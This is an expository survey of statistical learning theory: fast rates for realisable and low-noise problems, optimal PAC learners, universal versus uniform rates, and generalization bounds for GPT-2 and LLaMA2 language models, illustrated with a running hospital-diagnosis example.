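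With zero errors, kl(0‖p) = −ln(1−p), and the bound equals (1−p)^n. For the 0-1 loss, this is exactly the probability that a predictor with risk p makes no errors on n records. Setting it equal to 0.05 for n = 10,000 gives p = 0.0003, so the hospital can put the risk at no more than 0.03%. The square-root form gives 0.0122 for the same records, and reaching 0.0003 with it would take about 17 million error-free records. The table shows the upper limit on the risk for other numbers of errors.

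| Errors on 10,000 records | Square-root form | Bernstein, with v ≤ L(h) | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0122 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.0132 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.0222 | 0.0129 | 0.0126 |
| 800 | 0.0922 | 0.0873 | 0.0868 |
| 5,000 | 0.5122 | 0.5177 | 0.5122 |

At 5,000 errors the Bernstein form is worse than Hoeffding's, because it uses L(h), about 1/2, as a stand-in for a variance of 1/4.

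These differences affect how large a test set needs to be. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, practitioners typically hold back 10% to 35% of their data for testing. Far fewer records are enough if a predictor makes almost no errors. For example, 1,000 error-free records certify a risk of at most 0.003. Maurer's PAC-Bayes bound also starts from the KL divergence between two Bernoulli distributions. For a posterior concentrated on one of a million predictors, with no errors on 10,000 records, the bound is 0.0022 in that form and 0.0332 after conversion to a square root.

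### Classes with a perfect predictor

If some predictor in a finite class has zero risk, ERM always returns a predictor with no errors on the records. It can therefore return one with risk above ε only if that predictor made no errors. Each predictor with risk above ε has probability at most (1−ε)^n ≤ exp(−nε) of making no errors, so by the union bound the probability that any of them makes none is at most M exp(−nε). With probability at least 1−δ, the risk of ERM is therefore at most ln(M/δ)/n. For 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 records this is 0.001, compared with 0.037 without the zero-risk assumption. As in the realisable version of the two-coin problem, a single error rules out a bad predictor.

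For infinite classes, the ghost sample again reduces the problem to counting patterns. If a predictor makes k errors on the 2n real and ghost records, the chance that all k fall into the ghost half is at most 2^(−k), because any record is as likely to be real as ghost. Devroye and Lugosi quote the resulting bound, which Anselm Blumer and others published in 1989: ERM's risk exceeds ε with probability at most 2(2en/d)^d · 2^(−nε/2). For d = 10, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, this limits the risk to 0.026, compared with the margin of 0.138 from Sauer's and Massart's lemmas.

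Solving for ε gives a risk of order (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n. The power of n can't be improved, because no learner can guarantee a risk below order d/n. This follows from a distribution over d shattered types of patient, in which d−1 types each have probability 1/n and all other patients have the remaining type. Each rare type is missing from the records with probability about 1/e, and the learner then has to guess its label. Averaged over the possible labelings, the learner's risk is at least about (d−1)/(2en), or 0.00017 in the example.

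For some classes, the factor ln(n/d) is unavoidable if the learner is *proper*, meaning that it must return a predictor from the class, as ERM does. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth avoided the factor with a method that predicts one hidden diagnosis at a time.

For the 10,000 records and one new patient, we build a graph with a node for every pattern of answers that the class can produce on these 10,001 people. An edge joins two nodes if their patterns differ for exactly one person, and we put an arrow on each edge in advance. When one diagnosis is hidden, at most two patterns fit the others. If there are two, an edge joins them, and we predict the diagnosis in the pattern its arrow points to. If the class has VC dimension d, no part of the graph has more than d times as many edges as nodes, which lets us choose the arrows so that at most d of them point away from any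 node.

If we hide each person's diagnosis in turn, at most d of the 10,001 predictions are wrong. The new patient is equally likely to be any of these people, so the expected risk is at most d/(n+1), or about 0.001 for d = 10. This upper bound is about six times the lower bound.

Steve Hanneke was the first to obtain the same order with probability 1−δ, in 2016. Mathiasen and colleagues list simpler methods that also attain it, including bagging (a vote among predictors trained on random resamples of the data) and, most recently, a majority vote of three predictors that each fit the records perfectly.

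### Between perfect and useless

A hospital's best predictor is rarely perfect, but it may be nearly so. The bound that joins the realisable and agnostic regimes is, up to a constant factor,

> L(ĥ) − L* ≤ √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, the second term is 0.0013. The first is 0.0114 when L* = 0.1 and 0.0011 when L* = 0.001. The first term eventually dominates for any fixed positive L*, but only after about 13,000 records when L* = 0.001. Li and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the best predictor errs once in a trillion cases. We could not distinguish this problem from a realisable one with any realistic sample, yet the bound √(d/n) is the same as for L* = 1/3.

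A matching lower bound is due to Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi, although Mathiasen and colleagues note that this exact form requires combining several of their results. The bound's first term comes from Devroye and Lugosi's mixture of certain and uncertain patients. Suppose 20% of patients belong to nine types whose outcomes are nearly fair coin flips, and everyone else always gets "no". L* is then slightly below 0.1. Among the uncertain patients, the learner faces nine two-coin problems with about 2,000 records in total. Its excess risk there is about 0.17√(9/2,000) = 0.0114, which adds 0.0023 to the overall risk. In general, a share s of uncertain patients adds excess risk of order s√(d/(sn)) = √(sd/n), and L* is about s/2.

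### What proper learners lose

In *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, Steve Hanneke, Kasper Green Larsen and Nikita Zhivotovskiy show that for ERM and every other proper learner, the first term of the joined bound must be larger by a factor of order √(ln(1/L*)) on some classes.

Their hard case uses a class in which every predictor predicts "no" for exactly d types of patient and "yes" for all others. Every patient has the disease, so a proper learner must choose d types to get wrong, and it should choose the rarest.

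Suppose there are 1,000 types and d = 10. Ten special types are half as common as the others, so 10,000 records contain about five of each special type and ten of each ordinary type. The best predictor in the class answers "no" for the special types and has L* = 0.005. But about ten of the 990 ordinary types will have three records or fewer by chance. ERM answers "no" for the ten types with the fewest records, and on average about eight of these are ordinary, so its risk is about 0.009. A learner that is not restricted to the class answers "yes" for everyone.

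The factor √(ln(1/L*)) is modest in practice, at only 2.1 for L* = 0.01 and 2.6 for L* = 0.001. The same paper gives the first learner that avoids it for most values of L*. This learner searches for two nearly optimal predictors that often disagree. Suppose each errs on 8% of patients and they disagree on 4%. Exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so disagreements account for 4 of their combined 16 percentage points of error. The other 12 come from the 6% of patients on whom both err. The error rate among the 96% on whom they agree is therefore only 6.25%. The learner repeats this step to make the remaining problem easier, then runs ERM separately on the patients with and without disagreement.

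The second term of the bound has an extra factor of ln⁵(n/d). This factor is about 15,700 when n/d = 1,000, so the guarantee is optimal only when L* is well above d/n.

### A learner that attains the bound for every L*

Mathiasen and colleagues removed the last logarithms in August 2026. Like Haussler and colleagues, they predict one hidden diagnosis at a time, but they don't assume that some predictor in the class gets every diagnosis right. Their graph is therefore the whole cube of 2^n labelings, with an edge between any two that differ for one patient. Each edge is given an arrow, and the number of wrong predictions is the number of arrows that point away from the true labeling.

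Suppose the best predictor in the class makes k errors on these n patients. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that one can choose the arrows so that, for every labeling, at most

> k + 120√(dk) + 7202d

of them point away. The coefficient 1 in front of k is essential, because a larger one would multiply L* itself. An earlier construction by Long had a coefficient of 15, which does no harm only when L* is close to zero.

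We construct the arrows by running ERM on random subsets of the patients. We toss a coin for each patient, fit the class to the patients whose coins land on heads, and predict the diagnoses of the rest. The fit doesn't use the hidden diagnosis, so it makes the same prediction for both ends of an edge and is wrong for exactly one of them. Averaging over the coin tosses gives each end a weight, and the two weights sum to 1. For every labeling and every group of patients, the sum of the weights is at most k plus a term that measures how well the class fits random signs on that group. We bound this term by chaining, then use Hall's theorem on matchings to turn the fractional weights into arrows.

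So far, this controls only an average over hidden diagnoses. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1−δ, the learner trains on the first third of the records, adds the second third one record at a time, and averages the scores from these stages. It then uses the last third to choose the cut-off above which a score means "yes". A majority vote would be simpler, but it can double the risk, which is acceptable only if L* = 0. Zou uses the same last two steps for predictors that are undefined on some inputs.

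The theorem is a result about rates and has no use as a numerical guarantee. With its constant of 200 million, the final bound for L* = 0, d = 10 and δ = 0.05 drops below 1 only after about 3.4 billion records, while the older ERM bound already gives 0.026 for 10,000. The learner would also have to choose arrows for a cube with an enormous number of corners.

*Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (2026) points out that a shattered set of patients that has probability zero almost surely never appears in the data. A learner whose guarantee depends only on the patients in its data can therefore replace d in that guarantee with a dimension that ignores such sets.

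Li and colleagues extend the joined bound to problems with more than two possible diagnoses. Two dimensions then take the place of d, and for two diagnoses both equal the VC dimension. The *Natarajan dimension* d_N is the largest number of patients for whom one can pick two candidate diagnoses each so that the class produces every combination. The *Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension* d_DS relaxes this. It asks only for a finite set of patterns in which, for every pattern and every patient, some other pattern differs for that patient alone. Up to logarithms, the optimal excess risk is

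> √(L*d_N/n) + d_DS/n.

Their learner first builds a short list of possible diagnoses for each patient, then chooses one. Leaving the correct diagnosis off the list contributes error of order d_DS/n, and choosing badly from the list accounts for the rest of the error. Their matching lower bound has explicit constants of 1/12 and 1/15, and they verified the main theorems in the proof checker Lean.

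### Labels without randomness

A detailed enough scan may determine a diagnosis completely, even if no predictor in the hospital's class captures the rule. The labels then contain no randomness, but L* can still be large. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study whether deterministic labels are enough for a fast rate.

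The answer depends on the *diameter* K of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its predictors differ. If K is finite, a learner can memorise the diagnosis of every input it has seen, because that diagnosis never changes. For fixed d and δ, it needs on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples for an excess risk of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and for some classes no learner does better. The best earlier upper bound was of order K/ε.

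If K is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a continuous marker, the required sample size remains of order 1/ε². Suppose a separate toss of a slightly biased coin permanently fixes the diagnosis at each marker level. A hospital that sees each level at most once cannot tell these fixed diagnoses from random ones. Variation that the class cannot explain therefore slows learning whether the diagnoses are fixed or random.

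### Noise away from the decision boundary

Learning can be fast even when L* is large. ERM ranks a predictor h above the best predictor g when h makes fewer errors on the records, so the comparison depends on the difference Z between their losses on the same patient. Z is zero whenever h and g agree. If predictors that are nearly as good as g also agree with it on nearly all patients, Z has a small variance and ERM needs fewer records to tell them apart.

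The *Bernstein condition* expresses this with an exponent β between 0 and 1 and a constant B. For every h in the class,

> E(Z²) ≤ B (L(h) − L*)^β.

Peter Bartlett and Shahar Mendelson named the Bernstein condition in 2006. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) explains that β determines the order of the rate, while B affects only the constant. A short argument in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows why. The excess risk E of ERM is at most of order σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of Z. Under the Bernstein condition with β = 1, σ² is at most BE, so E is at most of order √(BE/n). Dividing by √E and squaring shows that E is at most of order B/n. The same steps for general β give a bound of order (B/n)^(1/(2−β)).

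For a finite class with losses in [0,1], a lemma in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) supplies the constants. With probability at least 1−δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most

> (2(B + 1/3) ln(M/δ)/n)^(1/(2−β)).

Up to constants, the rate is (ln M/n)^(1/(2−β)). Every bounded loss satisfies the condition with β = 0 for some B, as *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) notes, and this gives the square-root rate. At β = 1 the rate is ln M/n. In realisable problems g never errs, so Z² = Z for the 0-1 loss, and the condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1. Alquier shows that when L* = 0 the condition also holds with β = 1 for other bounded losses, with B equal to the largest possible loss.

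An intermediate case is perhaps the most natural for a hospital. Suppose marker levels are uniform on [0,1] and a patient with level x has the disease with probability x. The best threshold is 1/2, with risk L* = 1/4. A threshold at 1/2 + u classifies a share u of patients differently, but its excess risk is only u², because those patients are almost evenly split between diseased and healthy. So E(Z²) is the square root of the excess risk, and the condition holds with β = 1/2 and B = 1. The rate is n^(−2/3), so eight times as many records divide the bound by four.

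*Tsybakov's noise condition* describes such problems through the patients themselves. Write η(x) for the probability that a patient with input x has the disease. The condition requires, for some α between 0 and 1 and some constant C,

> P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^(α/(1−α)) for all t > 0,

and that the class contain the *Bayes rule*, which answers "yes" exactly when η(x) is at least 1/2. Tsybakov's condition implies the Bernstein condition with β = α. In the example, the probability on the left is 2t, so α = 1/2.

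*Massart's condition* is stricter. It also requires the Bayes rule to lie in the class, but rules out probabilities near 1/2 by requiring |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ γ for every x. Disagreeing with g at any x then raises the expected loss there by at least 2γ, so the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1/(2γ). If no patient has a disease probability between 40% and 60%, then B = 5. For 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 records, the bound is 0.011, even though L* may be as high as 0.4.

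For VC classes, Massart and Nédélec prove that the excess risk of ERM under this condition is of order d/(2γn), up to a logarithm, when 2γ exceeds √(d/n). For smaller γ, the condition does not improve the order √(d/n). With d = 10 and 10,000 records, the rate changes at γ = 0.016, and the hardest coins from the lower bound, with γ = 0.0119, fall below that value. The logarithm disappears for some classes, but for rules that compare a weighted sum of markers with a cut-off, no learner can avoid it while some noise remains.

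The corresponding question for Tsybakov's condition was open for twenty years until *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) settled it. For large enough n, the paper's learner has an excess risk of order ((d + ln(1/δ))/n)^(1/(2−α)) with probability at least 1−δ, which matches the known lower bound. It divides the patients into regions with roughly constant noise levels and looks for a predictor whose error is within a separate limit in each region. The learner is proper, meaning that it always chooses a predictor from the class, whereas optimal learning in the realisable case requires predictors outside the class.

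A suitable loss can also give a fast rate, without any condition on the noise. Suppose the hospital predicts the probability η(x), the loss is squared error, and the class contains η. The excess risk of a prediction rule f is then the average of (f − η)². Massart and Nédélec's calculation shows that E(Z²) is at most twice this average, so the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and B = 2, even if every diagnosis is a fair coin flip. Deciding whether η(x) is above or below 1/2 can therefore be harder than estimating η(x) to within a small squared error. The square-root rate in the two-coin problem depends on both the noise and the jump in the 0-1 loss.

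### Which assumptions a hospital can check

Testing on fresh records can show that L* is small. If a predictor in the class makes ten errors on 10,000 such records, its risk is at most 0.0020 with 95% confidence, and L* is no larger than that risk. No sample can prove that L* is exactly zero, but the joined bound does not require L* to be zero. In the earlier example, raising L* from 0 to 0.0003 adds only 0.0006 to the bound's first term.

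The noise conditions are much harder to verify. Massart's condition applies to every type of patient, including rare ones. Even for one type, distinguishing a disease probability of 60% from one of 50% takes at least about 80 records if both error probabilities are to be 5% or less. If marker levels vary continuously, the hospital has at most one record per level, and it cannot tell from a single diagnosis whether the probability was 50% or 100%. Massart's and Tsybakov's conditions also require the Bayes rule to lie in the class, so the hospital would have to know that no rule outside the class does better than the best rule in it.

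Hanneke and colleagues consider realisability usually too restrictive in practice. They also doubt that noise stays bounded away from 1/2, since some inputs, such as blurry images and ambiguous texts, are much harder to label than others. Tsybakov's condition allows for such cases if they are rare, but its α depends on the unknown distribution.

ERM does not use β or B, so it benefits from a favourable distribution automatically. But if the hospital has to choose a sample size in advance, the number depends on what it can assume about the distribution. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.01 among 1,000 thresholds with 95% confidence, it needs about 10,600 records if no disease probability lies between 40% and 60%, and about 26,400 if the probability rises evenly as in the uniform example. If it cannot justify either assumption, it needs about 134,000 by Hoeffding's inequality.

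## One fixed distribution instead of the worst case

The noise conditions speed up learning by excluding some distributions. Learning can also be faster than 1/√n without excluding any, as long as the patient population stays fixed as the number of records grows.

### The order of the choices

In the minimax lower bounds, the distribution is chosen after n and the learner, so it can differ for each sample size. Antos and Lugosi (1997) point out in *Strong minimax lower bounds for learning* that such bounds do not rule out a learner whose error shrinks exponentially on every distribution as n grows.

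Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, therefore define a different kind of rate. A class is learnable at the *universal rate* R(n) if there is a learner such that, for every distribution, there are constants C and c with

> expected excess risk ≤ C · R(cn) for all n.

Here we fix the distribution first and then choose the constants, which may depend on it. The earlier bounds all give a *uniform rate*, meaning that the same constants must work for every distribution.

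Practitioners who plot test error against the number of training examples use one source of data for the whole curve, so what they see is closer to a universal rate. To see a uniform rate, they would have to repeat the experiment with many sources and keep only the worst result at each sample size. In experiments in the early 1990s, David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro found that errors can fall much faster than the uniform theory predicts.

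### A coin that stays the same

Return to the class with only two predictors, "always 0" and "always 1", and suppose that 55% of the hospital's patients have the disease, so that γ = 0.05. ERM follows the majority of the records, and the earlier Hoeffding bound for majority vote gives

> expected excess risk ≤ 2γ exp(−2nγ²) = 0.1 exp(−0.005n).

The table compares this bound with ERM's actual excess risk on the same coin and on the hardest coin for each n.

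| Records n | Bound for γ = 0.05 | Excess risk for γ = 0.05 | Excess risk for the hardest coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.061 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 0.0135 | 0.0022 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000 | 0.00067 | 0.00008 | 0.0054 |
| 2,500 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0034 |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.0017 |

At 100 records, the bound is useless because picking a predictor at random has an expected excess risk of only 0.05. The fixed coin is almost as hard as the hardest coin at this sample size. At 10,000 records, ERM almost never picks the wrong predictor on the fixed coin, but it still often does on the hardest coin.

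Each coin is the hardest at some sample size, about 57 records for γ = 0.05 and about 5,700 for γ = 0.005. Beyond that size, its excess risk soon drops far below that of coins closer to fair. Each coin's excess risk falls exponentially in n, but the largest excess risk at each n is 0.17/√n.

### Three universal rates for ERM

In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) determine ERM's universal rate for every class of at least three yes/no predictors. They assume nothing about the distribution and let ERM break ties in the worst possible way. The table lists their universal rates beside the uniform ones. Its last column, for realisable problems, comes from Hanneke and Xu (2024), *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*.

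| Class | Uniform rate | Universal rate | Universal rate, realisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | 1/√n | exponential | exponential |
| Infinite, finite VC dimension | 1/√n | o(1/√n) | 1/n or (ln n)/n |
| Infinite VC dimension | none | arbitrarily slow, or no convergence | arbitrarily slow, or no convergence |

The notation o(1/√n) means that the excess risk multiplied by √n tends to zero. For example, 1/(√n ln n) and n^(−0.51) are both o(1/√n), but 0.001/√n is not. So if the VC dimension is finite, the excess risk of ERM on any fixed distribution shrinks faster than 1/√n.

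The 1/√n rate may still be almost right for a fixed distribution. Hanneke and Xu prove that for every function T(n) that is o(1/√n), some distribution keeps ERM's excess risk at or above T(n) for infinitely many n. So no bound of the form C n^(−a) with a > 1/2 can hold for every distribution, even if C depends on the distribution. For example, when a = 0.51, the function T(n) = 1/(√n ln n) eventually exceeds C n^(−0.51) for any C, so the distribution that the theorem gives for this T violates the bound.

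The condition of at least three predictors excludes classes made up of a predictor and its opposite, such as "always 0" and "always 1". In a realisable problem, a single record shows which of the two is perfect. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) use two coins, which land on 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3, to cover this case when labels are noisy. Any learner's expected excess risk exceeds exp(−n)/3 for infinitely many n on at least one of the coins, so exponential decay is the fastest possible rate here too.

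### Why finite classes are exponentially fast

For a fixed distribution and a finite class of M predictors, the smallest positive excess risk r does not depend on n. ERM can return a predictor that is not among the best only if some predictor's empirical risk differs from its risk by at least r/2. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this happens with probability at most 2M exp(−nr²/2), which also bounds the expected excess risk.

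But the exponential decay may start very late. Suppose again that marker levels are uniform on [0,1] and a patient with level x has the disease with probability x. Let the class contain the 1,000 thresholds 0.001, 0.002, …, 1. The best threshold is 0.5, and its two neighbours have an excess risk of 0.001², so r is one millionth. The bound falls below 1 only after about 15 trillion records.

That figure is pessimistic, but even with a billion records, each neighbouring threshold makes fewer errors than the best one in about 16% of samples. Up to roughly that sample size, the excess risk falls at the rate n^(−2/3), as it does for the class of all real thresholds on this population. For any realistic hospital, the noise near the best threshold determines the rate, and the finiteness of the class makes no difference.

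### Why finite VC dimension gives o(1/√n)

For an infinite class, there may be no smallest positive excess risk. Hanneke and Xu's proof uses the fact that good predictors closely resemble essentially optimal ones. Since the VC dimension is finite, ERM's excess risk tends to zero, so it eventually falls below any given ε. Let σ² be the largest share of patients on which a predictor with excess risk below ε can disagree with the nearest essentially optimal predictor. On any fixed distribution, σ² tends to zero with ε, because a finite set of predictors can approximate the whole class to any given accuracy.

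When ERM compares two predictors, only the patients on whom they disagree matter, so the difference between their losses has a variance of at most σ². A version of Bernstein's inequality that covers all pairs of predictors at once then gives an excess risk of order

> √(σ² d ln(1/σ²)/n),

plus a term of order d/n, up to a logarithm. Since σ² tends to zero as n grows, this is o(1/√n). The Bernstein condition from the study of fast rates specifies how quickly σ² must shrink, and so it yields a definite power of n. Without such a condition, σ² may shrink as slowly as one likes.

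The matching lower bound uses one distribution that contains infinitely many two-coin problems. For thresholds, these can be at the marker levels 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, with "no" as the more likely diagnosis at each. A threshold just below the i-th level gives "no" at all the earlier levels and "yes" at the i-th. Every infinite class contains a similar sequence of inputs, which Hanneke and Xu call an *infinite eluder sequence*.

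Let the i-th level have a share pᵢ of the patients and a coin with bias γᵢ. A sample of n = 1/(8γᵢ²) records is too small to identify the i-th coin reliably, even if every record came from that level. If the later levels are so rare that they probably don't appear in the sample, ERM answers wrongly at the i-th level or an earlier one with at least constant probability. Its expected excess risk is then at least of order pᵢγᵢ, or pᵢ/√n.

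The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so they must tend to zero, which is why one distribution cannot keep the excess risk at a constant times 1/√n for ever. But we can make the shares shrink as slowly as we like relative to n by spacing the hard sample sizes further apart. In this construction, meeting the target 1/(√n ln n) requires the logarithm of each hard sample size to be at least of the order of the previous size. If one of them is 10,000, the next has thousands of digits, so the "infinitely many n" can be sample sizes that no one will ever collect.

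### Why infinite VC dimension gives no rate

If the VC dimension is infinite, blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more patient types replace the single levels. The class can label each block in every possible way without changing its labels on earlier blocks. The more likely diagnosis now occurs 75% of the time, so the labels are only moderately noisy.

At the hard sample sizes, the expected number of records from a block is at most its number of types, so on average a constant fraction of its types is missing from the sample. ERM may be wrong on every missing type. Its excess risk is then proportional to the block's share of the patients, which can shrink more slowly than any given rate, even 1/ln ln n.

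On some classes ERM does not converge. Hanneke and Xu's 2024 example is a class containing "always yes" and every rule that answers "yes" on only finitely many marker levels. If everyone is sick and the levels vary continuously, ERM may choose the rule that answers "yes" only for the levels in the records, and its risk is 1 however many records there are.

### Learners other than ERM

Some learners have better universal rates than ERM. Hanneke and Moran find four possible optimal rates: exponential, nearly exponential, o(1/√n) and arbitrarily slow. "Nearly exponential" means that a learner can achieve any rate exp(−ψ(n)) where ψ(n)/n tends to zero, such as exp(−n/ln n), but not exp(−cn).

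Which rate applies to an infinite class depends partly on a game in which an opponent names one patient at a time and we choose the diagnosis. The class has an *infinite Littlestone tree* if the opponent can always find another patient for whom both answers remain possible, whatever we chose before. No learner can guarantee a better rate than o(1/√n) for such a class. Real thresholds are an example, because there is always another level between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". If the marker takes only positive whole-number values, the first "yes" leaves finitely many thresholds, so the game can continue for ever only if we always answer "no". The class therefore has no infinite Littlestone tree, and the best learner achieves a nearly exponential rate, although ERM still guarantees only o(1/√n).

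For realisable problems, fixing the distribution often improves the bound by only a constant factor. Antos and Lugosi consider rules that compare a weighted sum of k markers with a cut-off. They show that for any learner, there is a fixed distribution and a perfect rule for which the expected risk exceeds a value just under k/(2n) for infinitely many n. With nine markers, this value is nearly 4.5/n, less than half the uniform upper bound of 10/(n+1).

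The two criteria can also favour different learners. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study squared loss, for which the best uniform rate over M predictors is (ln M)/n. ERM has to pick a single predictor, so its uniform rate is no better than √(ln M/n), but on each fixed distribution its probability of failing to pick a best predictor falls exponentially in n. Several averaging methods attain the best uniform rate but not the exponential one, because they keep giving some weight to inferior predictors. Q-aggregation, which chooses its weights partly by how much the predictions differ, achieves both.

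For some countably infinite classes, any method that keeps the worst-case excess risk at order 1/√n has some fixed distribution on which its failure probability falls no faster than about exp(−c√n) along a sequence of sample sizes.

### No sample size in advance

The universal rates are consistent with the minimax lower bounds because the constants in the universal rates depend on the unknown distribution. To bring the expected excess risk of majority vote below 0.001, a hospital needs about 540 records if γ = 0.05 and about 28,900 if γ = 0.0022. The exponential rate holds for both populations, so a hospital that does not know γ cannot use it to choose between these sample sizes. It has to plan for the larger one, which is also what the exact minimax formula gives.

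The records can show afterwards that the problem was easy. If 5,500 of 10,000 patients have the disease, Hoeffding's inequality implies that a majority this large would have had probability at most exp(−50) if the disease were the less common outcome. If only 5,040 have it, that majority could easily have occurred even if the probability of disease were slightly below one half.

### Choosing a predictor and measuring its risk

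Fixing the distribution does not make the empirical risk of a predictor converge faster to its true risk. By the earlier central-limit calculation, the mean absolute gap between the two is of order 1/√n for a single predictor on every distribution, unless its true risk is 0 or 1. With γ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, ERM is practically certain to choose "always 1", whose true risk is 0.45, but the empirical risk still differs from 0.45 by 0.0040 on average.

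ERM would choose wrongly only if the share of sick patients in the records were below 50%, when the expected share is 55%. With 10,000 records, that gap is ten standard deviations, and the number grows like √n. The typical error in measuring the risk is about one standard deviation at any sample size, so it shrinks only like 1/√n.

Choosing has a further advantage for thresholds. In the uniform example, the thresholds 0.5 and 0.51 disagree on 1% of patients. With 10,000 records, the empirical risk of each has a standard deviation of 0.0043, but the difference between the two risks has a standard deviation of only 0.001, because their errors on the other 99% of patients are the same and cancel.

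How much data a hospital needs therefore depends on whether it must only choose a good predictor or also report that predictor's risk. For the coin with γ = 0.05, about 540 records bring the expected excess risk below 0.001, but measuring the chosen predictor's risk with a mean error of 0.001 takes about 158,000 records.

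## Bounds computed for trained models

Fresh records are enough to measure the risk of a fixed predictor. To bound the risk of a neural network from its own training data, we also need a measure of the network's complexity. The simplest measure is the number of weights, which for most networks is so large that the bound carries no information.

### Vacuous bounds

A bound is *vacuous* if it rules out nothing that anyone would have considered possible. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, give the example of an upper bound on a classifier's error that exceeds 100%. For losses without a natural maximum, researchers usually compare the bound with the loss of random guessing.

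For networks with N weights of b bits each, ln M = bN ln 2, so the union bound's margin is below 1 only if the weights take up fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example. A classifier with 10 million 16-bit weights and 60,000 training images has 2,667 bits of weights per image, which gives a margin of 30.

*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) lists bounds based on other classical measures, such as the VC dimension or the size of the weights, as vacuous for deep networks. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can be informative but usually apply only to a modified network, for instance one with random or coarsely rounded weights.

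### Capping the loss of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, which equals 1.44 bits. For a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess has a loss of ln V = 10.8 nats.

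*Prediction smoothing* caps this otherwise unbounded loss by mixing the model's probabilities with the uniform distribution:

> smoothed probability = (1−α) × model's probability + α/V.

Every token now has a probability of at least α/V, so the loss is at most ln(V/α). With α = 0.1 and V = 50,000, this cap is 13.1 nats, and smoothing adds at most −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats to the loss on any token. With α = 0.001, smoothing adds at most 0.001 nats, but the cap rises to 17.7 nats. A higher cap widens the margin, so the best α depends on the size of the complexity term.

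### Counting tokens instead of documents

Tokens within a document are not independent, even if the documents in a training set are, so the first informative bounds for language models counted each document as one example. With so few examples, an informative bound required compressing the models so heavily that they produced ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. They applied the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to the difference between the loss on each token and its expected value given the preceding text. For the weights in the Occam bound, they used the size of the compressed model file. If D is the number of tokens and Δ the range of the smoothed loss, then with probability at least 1−δ

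> average expected loss ≤ average observed loss + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2D)).

The left side keeps every context from the training text and redraws only the next token, so the guarantee does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still meaningful, because most contexts allow many continuations and a model that had merely memorised the one in the training text would do badly.

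The bound was computed for published GPT-2 models on 9 billion tokens of web text, and for LLaMA2 models with 2-bit weights on 1.2 trillion tokens. The last column gives an upper bound on how often the model's most probable token is wrong.

| Model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Random guess, bits | Bound on top-guess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
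| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

None of these bounds is vacuous. Within each family, larger models generally fit the text better but have worse bounds, because the margin grows with the square root of the file size. At exactly two bits per weight, the margin is at least 0.95 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.0 bits for the 70-billion-parameter one.

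Lotfi and colleagues tested whether a bound of 7.6 bits reflects only simple statistics, such as which words are common, by computing the same bound for tables of token frequencies. The bound is 10.5 bits for a table that predicts from the previous token alone. It rises to 15.3 bits with the previous two tokens and 22.4 with four, because the tables become so large. For GPT-2, the bound is 7.9 bits when the model sees only the previous four tokens.

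### Using the variance of the losses

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does not use the variance of the losses. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality with a Bernstein-type inequality. David Freedman proved an inequality of this type for martingales in 1975, but it requires the true variance of each loss given the past, which nobody knows for natural text.

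Finzi and colleagues therefore compare each loss with a forecast, namely the loss that the model would have on average if its own probabilities for the next token were correct. The forecast depends only on earlier tokens, which is what the martingale argument requires. Let Σ measure how widely the losses scatter around these forecasts. It is at most twice their root-mean-square distance. The gap is then at most

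> ΔC + Σ√C, where C is the description length of the model in nats divided by D.

C also includes a term for δ, which is negligible here. If Σ is small, the gap is nearly proportional to C instead of √C.

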